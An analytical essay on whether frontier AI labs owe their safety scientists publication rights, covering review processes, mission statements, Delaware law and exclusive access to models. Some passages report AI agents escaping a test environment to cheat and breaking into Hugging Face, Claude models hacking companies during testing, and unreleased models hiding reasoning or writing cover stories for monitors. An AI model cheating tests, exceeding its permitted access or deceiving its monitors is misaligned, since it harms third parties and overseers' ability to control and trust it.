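# Whether frontier AI labs owe their researchers stronger publication rights than ordinary firms

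## What a scientist at an AI lab may publish, and who decides

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also employ scientists who study how the models could cause harm, escape human control or fail, and how to prevent this. A scientist who makes a safety finding, meaning a result of this work, usually wants to publish it. The company first puts the paper through publication review, an internal process in which it approves, changes, delays or refuses what its staff have written.

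Some people believe the labs owe these scientists a protected publication right, which would let them publish qualifying safety findings without their employer vetoing the publication or punishing them for it. Others see no reason why an AI company should give up a power that nearly every other company has.

### The ordinary firm

In most companies the question of what a scientist may publish rarely comes up, because the employer owns what its staff produce on the job. US copyright law treats the employer as the author of that work, and employment contracts usually transfer inventions to the employer too. A confidentiality agreement binds the scientist to keep the company's trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. That obligation normally outlasts the job. The company may reject a paper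 without giving a reason, and a scientist who publishes anyway risks dismissal and a lawsuit.

ServiceNow, a business software company, favors publishing research but decides what to publish on business grounds. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) describes its 55-person AI research group, which divides its time between science for publication and work on the company's products. The group is less likely to publish about technology currently going into a product. When it does, it replaces the company's datasets with public ones, and ServiceNow sometimes files for intellectual property protection before the paper comes out. The papers also help persuade customers and recruits that the company is serious about AI.

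Under the 1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure, the standard American text on the subject, university professors have "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results". The University of San Francisco's *Truth and Responsibility in Research*, a proposal for a workshop on academic freedom in corporate AI research, centres on this phrase. Tenure protects that freedom because a university cannot easily dismiss a tenured professor over an unwelcome paper. But Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a decisive shift of AI research to private laboratories with privileged access to data, computing power and engineers. Scientists who move to these laboratories lose the protection of tenure.

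The labs do enforce their confidentiality terms. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had violated its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Google's staff also signed a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for life. Unlike a confidentiality clause, it can cover opinions about publicly known facts. Staff at DeepMind's London lab, many of whom had signed to get the job, complained that it kept them from telling the public about harms from AI. One of them thought that even an unenforceable clause served to "basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). In November 2026 a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the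 clause against people who criticise it after leaving (Breese, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026). Google has also changed the contracts of new hires, though researchers still want it to amend the old ones (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026).

### One paper's way through review

Suppose a scientist finds that a safeguard stops working when a model runs for many hours on one task. The lab uses or tests the model but has not released it to the public. She wants to present the result at a conference with a fixed deadline. Each lab has its own process for handling such a paper. Most is publicly known about Google's, because a dispute in 2020 led to press coverage of its internal rules and emails.

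Review may begin before a paper is written, so a topic can be dropped without leaving a draft. Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had started a "sensitive topics" procedure that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they pursued certain subjects, including face analysis, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

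If the work goes ahead, the scientist writes a draft and shows it to colleagues and her manager. At Google, every paper meant for outside publication then went through a standard check for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, told staff that this check required two weeks, in an email published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. But employees who had looked at the internal records found that most reviews took place just before the conference deadline and 41 percent took place after it, according to Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*. When a company often waives a rule, its managers can choose when to enforce it.

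Lawyers and communications staff can change the paper without rejecting it. Dave and Dastin describe a senior manager who told authors, shortly before publication, to "take great care to strike a positive tone"; the authors then removed every reference to Google products. Another paper was published without its draft's passages on legal risk, after researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. A similar edit to the imagined paper might change "the safeguard in our next model fails after six hours" to "safeguards of this kind can degrade over long tasks". The second sentence is true but much less useful to anyone deciding whether to trust that model.

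Security staff worry that a paper on a broken safeguard may show readers how to break it. They may ask the scientist to leave out the prompts that caused the failure, or to wait until engineers have fixed it. The lab may also delay a paper for commercial reasons. Since 2025 Google DeepMind has held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to a Financial Times report excerpted by Slashdot. A delay can have the same effect as a refusal, because the scientist may miss a conference deadline, and after six months the lab may have replaced the model that the paper describes.

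Last, senior managers can stop a paper that has already passed internal review. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, got approval within a day for a paper on the risks of large language models, and the authors submitted it. Weeks later her manager's manager told her to retract it within about a week. In emails that Platformer published, Gebru said she could not learn who had objected, and that her manager could only read her the objections from a "privileged and confidential document". Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said that the authors had given a day's notice instead of two weeks, that a team from several departments had then found the paper below Google's standard, and that the authors had heard why. Gebru said she would leave unless she was given the reviewers' names and exact comments. Google says it accepted her resignation, and Gebru says Google fired her. The two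 accounts conflict on a good deal, but both describe a review that came after submission and a final decision by managers, and there was no appeal to anyone outside the chain of command.

### How the labs went from open to guarded

None of this would seem strange at a bank, but it does in AI because researchers in the field have traditionally published almost everything. University scientists made the early breakthroughs in machine learning and shared them in journals and at conferences. Hemmadi writes that in the mid-2010s US technology firms hired many of them and let them keep publishing. That permission was part of the jobs' appeal. Mark Zuckerberg announced Facebook's research lab, FAIR, in person at NeurIPS, one of the field's main academic conferences. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build the models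 behind ChatGPT.

Google had thus published the method a rival used to overtake it, and the industry noticed. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, companies began to treat their methods as something to sell. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that before then "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had brought in stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, citing seven current and former scientists at the lab. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher there said. Huang and Weinberg report in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that Meta put FAIR's papers through an additional review, which annoyed some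 of its scientists. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the heads of Stanford HAI add that Meta had announced drastic cuts to FAIR and that OpenAI and others had come to prefer blog posts to peer-reviewed papers. In June 2026 The Information mentioned in passing, as common knowledge, that frontier companies were publishing less of their research.

Google's "sensitive topics" rule, which dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, covered subjects that could embarrass the company or get it into legal trouble. It had little to do with rivals, whereas the later embargoes protect a commercial lead. A safety finding can fall under either kind of restriction, or both, because it may make the company look bad or reveal how an unreleased model works. Still, a lab that guards its training methods may keep publishing freely about safety. Dean counted more than 200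 Google papers on responsible AI in the year of the Gebru dispute. Measuring how much the labs hold back requires separate evidence.

### Four arrangements that people confuse

Arguments about whether AI scientists can "speak out" often run together four different arrangements.

| | Who speaks | To whom | About what | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected publication right | The scientist | The public | Safety findings that fit an agreed definition | Nobody; the employer may at most delay the paper briefly and cut secrets |
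| Whistleblower protection | Any worker | A listed recipient, usually an authority | Danger or lawbreaking | The employer may not punish the report, but the recipient decides what becomes public |
| Company's duty to disclose | The company | The public or a government | Whatever the law or promise covers, such as safety tests | The company itself, if the duty is only a promise |
| Outside evaluator's right to publish | The evaluator | The public | The model or practices it examined | The lab, by refusing access or, where the contract allows, by cutting the report |

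Ordinary contracts already give scientists who are not on the payroll something close to a protected publication right. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of hiring software, includes the agreement between its lead scientist and the company involved. The scientist is "free to publish" the results, but the company gets a copy 30 days ahead. The company may make the scientist delete its confidential information, but it must let the scientist disclose enough about the data for a complete and accurate account of the results. If the paper contains something patentable, the company may ask for up to 30 more days. It can therefore delay the paper by up to 60 days in total, but it cannot refuse publication.

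Whistleblower protection, unlike a right to publish, covers a worker who reports to someone, typically a regulator, who can investigate. The report need not be science, and the public may never see it. Newspapers use the word "whistleblower" more loosely. Breese applies it to Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned over Google's cloud contract with Israel and then criticised the company's business to journalists. Her relief came when Google said it would not enforce its clause, an assurance much weaker than a statutory bar on retaliation.

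A company's duty to disclose gives its scientists no right to publish. Companies usually disclose through a system card, a report published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The company writes the card, decides what goes in it, and may also decide when the duty applies. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was "not a frontier model". British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over a late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access and to publish its evaluations on a fixed timetable, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). A lab could meet both demands and still forbid its scientists to publish.

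Outside evaluators are people or organisations that test a lab's models or inspect its practices without being employed by it, sometimes from inside its offices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies were meanwhile seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One source told Reuters that the information a lab most wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and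 decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI replied that it removes secret details without approving whole reports, and that evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts.

Testing a model does not automatically give an evaluator the right to publish the results. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing body, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, then gave the company a confidential report and published no safety score. A lab can also refuse an evaluation, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Even so, the promises of September 2026 gave outsiders something they did not offer the labs' own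 scientists, who often know more.

### What "owe" can mean

A lab might be obliged to let its scientists publish legally, because a statute or court requires it; contractually, because it promised to; or morally, because refusing would wrong someone even if no judge would intervene. One obligation can easily exist without the others. In 2020 Google said on its public website that its scientists had "substantial" freedom. A researcher who joined because of that statement may have a fair moral complaint when managers block a paper, but no contractual claim, because the contract she signed gave the company the final say.

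It also matters whether the lab's obligation to allow publication is to the researcher or to the public. If it is to the researcher, she can waive it, and a lab could argue that she did so when she accepted the salary and signed the confidentiality terms. If it is to the public, she cannot waive it on the public's behalf. But then a thorough system card, an inspector or an outside evaluator might serve the public as well as the researcher's own paper. People who defend publication rights tend to switch between the two obligations without saying so, and an objection that defeats the researcher's claim may not defeat the public's.

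Researchers' publication rights at frontier labs must be compared with those at ordinary firms. A chip maker's chemist may discover that a solvent harms the people who work with it, and a bank's risk analyst may discover that its loans would all go bad together in a recession. Each knows of a danger before anyone outside the firm does, but few people think that either has a right to publish a paper on it over the employer's objection. Society relies on inspectors, disclosure rules and whistleblower laws instead. The question is whether something about frontier labs, such as the mission they profess or their sole access to the models, gives their scientists, or the public through them, a claim to publication that the chemist and the analyst lack. An argument that applies equally to every employer does not answer this question, and neither does an argument that labs should publish more if it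 lets them choose what to publish.

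## The view that a public mission creates a duty to publish

Frontier labs say that protecting people from the dangers of AI is part of their mission. A chip maker makes no such claim about the solvents it uses, and this is the most obvious difference between the labs' scientists and the chemist who discovers that a solvent is harmful. Some people conclude that the labs have given up part of an ordinary firm's freedom to keep research secret. Their argument has five steps.

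1. The lab says that it exists to make advanced AI safe and beneficial for everyone.
2. Staff, governments and the public rely on this when they take its jobs, approve its plans or trust its products.
3. A safety finding serves the purpose only if people outside the lab can use it.
4. Someone who invites others to rely on a purpose may not defeat it for private advantage.
5. So the lab may not suppress a safety finding for the reasons that an ordinary firm may.

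In the case of the scientist whose safeguard stops working after many hours, rival labs probably use similar safeguards. If her company fixes its own model and keeps the result to itself, the users of every other model remain exposed. A company that only wants a better product than its rivals can accept that outcome, but it is awkward for one that says it works for all of humanity.

Still, a lab also serves the public when it quietly repairs its own models, and only a few outsiders may need a given finding. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), written by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, an OpenAI team noticed as early as May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI's agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A paper in May might have alerted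 other companies, but a private warning might have done so too.

### What the labs have written

OpenAI's Charter, issued in April 2018, is the founding text that bears most directly on publication. In it, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for what a trustee owes a beneficiary. It also committed to safety research and to "driving the broad adoption of such research across the AI community". Other developers cannot adopt research they have never seen, so this clause is the argument's best support.

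The sentence about publication itself is weaker. OpenAI wrote that it was then publishing most of its research and that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". That is a forecast of what will matter, although it follows a commitment to provide "public goods" and a reader could fairly take it as part of that commitment. OpenAI was more exact elsewhere in the document, where it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to help that rival instead. It gave a typical trigger for doing so, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It set no trigger or deadline for publishing safety papers and did not define which papers count.

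Testifying to the US House of Representatives for OpenAI that same month, Clark (2018) gave legislators the Charter's text and described it as a document that "governs how we as an organization approach our mission".

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's fullest early statement, sorts the company's research into improving AI systems' general capabilities, training them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and testing whether that training works. Anthropic generally does not publish the capabilities research because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It said it had released a "steady stream" of safety research, which describes its practice but does not commit it to publishing any particular paper.

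Anthropic goes further in a later passage, writing that if AI safety proves to be unsolvable, its role will be to provide as much evidence of this as possible and to "sound the alarm". It added that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, so the company should always act as though it may be in that situation until it has enough evidence that it is not. Together, these statements imply that Anthropic cannot withhold its own evidence that safety methods fail, because it may have to prove to the world that they do. Anthropic did not spell out this inference, but *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to it by treating *Core views* as a commitment to act as if safety may be unsolvable.

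The purposes in the companies' legal charters are much broader. OpenAI's is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Neither mentions research papers, and the wording can change. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2021 certificate, which gave the goal as humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, complains that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement as it restructured. However, Delaware's Attorney General still included safe development in her October 2025 summary of the mission.

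### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named purpose.

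The main effect of a public benefit charter is to protect directors who give up some profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter as an example. He argues that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner, and that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could let a scientist publish a finding that loses the company customers, and shareholders would have little ground for complaint. The directors could also refuse. When the Trust that helps govern Anthropic was new, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described the aim as a legal structure that could "commit the company to safety and responsibility". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*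 says that the public benefit form gives the board "legal latitude", which describes the statute more accurately.

The directors have a duty to balance, but under the statute the public purpose does not give them "any duty to any person" with an interest in it. If a stockholder sues, the court will accept the directors' decision as long as it was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that refused to release a paper after hearing the arguments for and against would almost certainly meet this standard.

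Few people can bring the case. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. OpenAI is not listed, so the 2 percent threshold applies. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued its nonprofit foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion when the company restructured, so 2 percent was worth about $10 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and investors and current and former employees held the rest. Without a large investor, employees would have had to pool a great many shares to reach the threshold.

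Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 greatly reduced the shareholding needed to sue under this statute, from 2% of the company to $2 million in stock. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported an offer price of $83 and a value of roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading. At that value, 2% is $35 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares at the offer price, and an early employee could plausibly own that many. She would be suing as a stockholder, however, and her scientific work would give her no special standing. The court would ask whether the directors had balanced the interests sensibly, and they may never have seen her paper. Members of the public who don't hold enough shares can't sue under this statute.

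Stockholders also get little information to support a lawsuit. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes an annual benefit report to shareholders and the public, but Delaware requires only a statement to stockholders every two years, unless the company's own rules require more. The directors choose the standards for measuring the company's success.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Employees get a special class of shares with votes on a few questions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Scientists may therefore have some say over who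 oversees the company's mission, but this does not give them a say over what they publish.

OpenAI's purpose has more legal force because the company grew out of a charity. The Delaware Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Before she agreed not to oppose the restructuring, she obtained a commitment that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep publishing the Charter and to report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission. By September 2026 it had not issued the first report, which was not due for some weeks.

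Another term requires directors of OpenAI's operating company to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. If a refusal to publish a safety finding counts as a safety issue, the directors may not justify it by citing lost sales, as the directors of an ordinary firm could. But OpenAI has not publicly explained how far "safety and security" extends. Not For Private Gain's *November update* notes that the phrase covers the decisions of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. Safety papers normally go no higher than a manager, well below the committee and the board. Even Not For Private Gain, among OpenAI's closest critics, did not ask about the sharing of safety research when it listed eight topics for the company's first public report, though it did ask about the promise to assist a rival.

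Only the state can enforce these terms. The parties to the California agreement are OpenAI and the Attorney General, who acts for the people of the state, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. A researcher could write to the Attorney General but could not bring the claim herself. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, sued on his own behalf over its change of direction, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

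### Whether a mission is a promise

A lab may still wrong someone by suppressing a finding, even if nobody can sue. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an influential account of why promises bind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suppose Ann deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will do something. She knows that he wants to be assured of it, she acts in order to assure him, and both of them know all this. Ann must then do it unless Ben releases her or she has a special justification. She need not have said "I promise", so a mission statement might qualify. But the assurance must be to someone in particular and about a particular act.

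A recruit can meet both conditions. If a research director told her that she could publish her safety work, knowing that she would turn down a university post because of it, the company has a moral obligation to her even if her contract says otherwise. OpenAI's Charter alone gives her a much weaker claim, since it does not cover what individual scientists may publish. Much therefore depends on interviews and private conversations, and without a written record outsiders can only decide whose memory to trust. *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that it later did.

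California's Attorney General received a much clearer assurance. He recorded in the memorandum that he was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told him. He could also release the company, because the agreement ends if both sides consent in writing. However, OpenAI promised him a published Charter, an annual report and certain rules for its boards, but not the safety findings.

Humanity is a harder case because most people have never read OpenAI's Charter and have no expectations about it. They may benefit from a promise that OpenAI made to somebody else, as a child benefits when a friend promises her parents to look after her. If the friend neglects the child, her complaint is mainly about the neglect. Likewise, a member of the public who suffers because a lab hid a danger can complain about the danger without mentioning the mission.

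The philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Scanlon's account is circular, since Ben has no reason to feel assured unless he already thinks Ann is bound. Their objection is serious for mission statements. A company has strong commercial reasons to hide an embarrassing result, so a sensible reader will trust its stated aims only as far as something else holds the company to them. An agreement with a state official does this to some extent, but a statement on a web page mostly does not.

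Reliance theories base the duty on what people did because of the statement. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued that someone who knowingly leads others to rely on his future conduct must not then harm them by disappointing them. The contract scholar Patrick Atiyah went further and doubted that a promise has much force before anyone has relied on it or paid for it. On this view, a scientist who gave up a tenured post because of the statement has a strong claim, as does an official who dropped an objection. Most of the public has a weaker claim because it did nothing differently. Governments might have regulated sooner if the labs had sounded like ordinary companies, but that is very hard to show.

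Reliance also tends to support a weaker remedy than publication. Scanlon allows that someone who has given others an expectation that could leave them worse off, without promising anything, can sometimes make good by warning them in time or compensating them. A lab could announce that it will publish less from now on, and nobody who joined later could claim to have expected more. Anthropic has already loosened a far more specific pledge, its responsible scaling policy. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, the institute's Sarah Myers West described that policy as a promise to stop building models whose capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. The change does not prove that Anthropic was entitled to make it, but scientists would be unwise to base a publication right on something vaguer.

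Kant distinguished duties to do a specific thing from duties to adopt an end, such as helping others, which leave a person wide choice about when and how. A charity that pledges to end hunger does not wrong every hungry person it fails to feed, and a lab with few staff may likewise decide that a result is not worth the weeks it would take to write up. But this freedom covers only the choice between ways of pursuing the aim. A charity that burned grain to keep prices high would be working against its own purpose, and a lab does something similar when it blocks a finished paper because the result would embarrass the sales team. The mission probably does not oblige a lab to publish any given finding, but it does rule out some reasons for refusing. The philosopher Joseph Raz called a reason that rules out acting on other reasons "exclusionary". OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore stockholders'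 financial interests when they decide on safety has this form.

### When the mission calls for secrecy

A lab can reply that its mission sometimes requires it to withhold research, because some findings contain details that would help an attacker. The labs were also open about their intention to do so. OpenAI predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and Anthropic explained in 2023 why it withheld its capabilities work. Anyone who relied on these documents could therefore have known that the labs would not publish everything.

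The reply is much less convincing when a lab extends it to commerce. OpenAI argued in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and it now says that its structure lets its mission and commercial success "advance together". A manager could reason that humanity is better off if a careful lab leads, that a lead requires revenue, and that a frightening paper would reduce revenue. By this reasoning no commercial motive could ever conflict with the mission, so the mission would not constrain commercial decisions. OpenAI's commitments count against this argument. The company promised to help a rival in some circumstances, so it did not assume that its lead always serves humanity. It also accepted that its directors must not consider stockholders' profits in safety decisions.

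A duty to publish would not mean that the scientist should have the last word. A Harvard paper discussed by Fortune describes a "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The paper warns that such guardians may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intend. A scientist whose paper nobody can veto would be a guardian too. She knows her own result very well but may know little about the lab's other risks, and a striking publication helps her career. The managers who would overrule her also have something to gain. The mission does not supply a neutral judge, but it does let people ask the lab to justify its decisions in terms of the mission. In the case of the failing safeguard, the lab could justify on those grounds withholding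 the prompts until engineers had fixed the fault, but it would struggle to justify deleting the product's name.

### Labs that promise nothing

If the duty comes from what a lab has said, a lab that says nothing has no duty. Google DeepMind belongs to a conventional company. Google did put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but ABC News notes that the motto was not legally binding. Lawyers who took the argument seriously would advise their clients to promise less. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's stock filing already shows a company trying to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, though any company's lawyers write cautiously for investors.

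Promises bind only those who make them. A neighbour who promised to help with a move is not excused because other neighbours never offered. It is also fair to hold the labs that made promises to their word because they gained from it. OpenAI obtained donations and the consent of two attorneys general, and a lab with no public mission would find it harder to recruit scientists who want to work on safety.

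This answer settles what is fair between companies, but it does nothing for people exposed to models from a lab that never claimed to serve humanity. A hidden flaw is just as dangerous to them whether or not the developer made that claim. Laws can apply to both kinds of lab, and in its *Public policy agenda*, OpenAI supports state laws on public risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

The argument also applies to companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are public benefit corporations too. If a public purpose were enough to create a duty to publish, a lens researcher at Warby Parker could invoke it, but a scientist at a frontier lab with no such purpose could not. Most people who want publication rights for AI scientists would find this backwards, because they worry that the models are dangerous and that only the lab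 can examine them before release.

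## The view that exclusive access creates a duty to publish

A lab may be the only organisation able to see a danger in its models. According to the argument from exclusive access, this gives the lab a duty to publish even if it has promised nothing, so the argument applies to Google DeepMind as much as to OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, each lab has an epistemic monopoly, meaning that it alone controls access to a kind of knowledge.

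In most of science, someone else eventually finds a suppressed result. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most scientific discoveries are made independently by several people. If a chip maker suppresses its chemist's paper on a harmful solvent, a university toxicologist can buy the solvent and find the same harm. The harm done by suppressing a finding is therefore roughly the harm that publishing it would prevent each month, multiplied by the number of months until someone else makes it public. If the finding is about an unreleased AI model, that may never happen, because nobody outside the lab has the model.

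Moral philosophers make a similar point about rescue. When a swimmer gets into trouble off a crowded beach, any one bystander can reasonably hope that a stronger swimmer will go in, but someone alone on the beach cannot leave the rescue to others. A general mission leaves a lab free to choose how to pursue it. A lab that alone knows of a danger loses much of that freedom, because nobody else can act on what it knows. Its duty is arguably stronger than the bystander's, since it built the model and decided who could examine it.

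### What only the lab can see

Outsiders usually reach a model through the website or programming interface that customers use, which gives them much less access than the lab's own scientists have.

| Material | What the lab's scientists can do | What outsiders can do through a public interface |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Run any test, with or without safeguards | Nothing before release, and nothing ever if the lab keeps the model for its own use |
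| Released models | Study the internal computations, remove safeguards, compare versions | Send prompts, study the answers and try to get round the safeguards |
| Training checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) | Find out when a bad habit appeared and what may have caused it | Nothing |
| Reasoning records (the text a model writes while working on a problem) | Read them in full and search them in bulk | Usually read a summary, if anything |
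| Internal incident logs | Reconstruct what a model did and what the monitors missed | Learn what a victim notices or the company announces |

Outsiders can still discover a lot, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests or whether its behaviour changes during a long task. If the lab released the model whose safeguard stops working after many hours, an outsider could find the fault by running the model for that long. But she could not find it before release, and she would not know whether the lab had already found it.

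The model that customers use may also differ from the one that staff use. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the labs' published evaluations may not reflect how they use the models (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought missing safeguards may have been a factor in recent incidents, though he did not point to a specific one.

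The companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Labs can have good reasons to turn off safeguards in a test, because a filter that blocks a model also hides what the model can do. But a customer who tested only the public versions would have learned little about either risk.

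The Hugging Face case also shows how little a victim can find out. Hugging Face could disclose in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but only OpenAI's records could show that the agents had escaped from a test in order to cheat on it.

The labs' exclusive access may soon widen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in internal tests. Some researchers had seen models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for human monitors. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If the labs did that, outsiders would have no interface for testing the strongest models.

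These sources are anonymous and describe fears and impressions, without measurements that a reader could check. The unreleased models are undoubtedly far ahead, since an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Only the companies can currently establish whether these models are as hard to control as the sources believe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

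The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best known of the government testing bodies that could weaken the monopoly, but its access depends on permission. After Anthropic declined to submit a model in early September 2026, Semafor reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The White House wanted to ensure first that American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

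The restriction did not last. By 11 October the Telegraph was reporting that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In the meantime, AISI could have tested the models as a customer, since they were already on sale. But it lost the chance to examine them before their public release, which is the main reason for having such an institute. Evaluators who do get access still face the labs' contractual limits on what they publish.

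### How long the monopoly lasts

The strongest factual objection to the argument is that outsiders can study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A researcher who has a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, read its reasoning in full and inspect its internal computations without asking anyone. If open-weight models soon match the labs' best models, university researchers may publish a finding a few months after a company suppresses it.

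*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay using an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available proprietary model first matched that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

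Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones tend to be longer for hacking than for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at about the level proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the difference between their figures does not mean that the gap widened over the summer. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

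These delays are short compared with the years that a drug's side effect can go unnoticed, so the labs do not have a permanent monopoly on knowledge of what advanced AI can do. But the figures understate how long the monopoly lasts, because they start from the day a proprietary model went on sale. A lab's scientists can start studying a model months before that day, and as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A suppressed finding could therefore stay hidden for the published lag plus this private period, whose length the public does not know.

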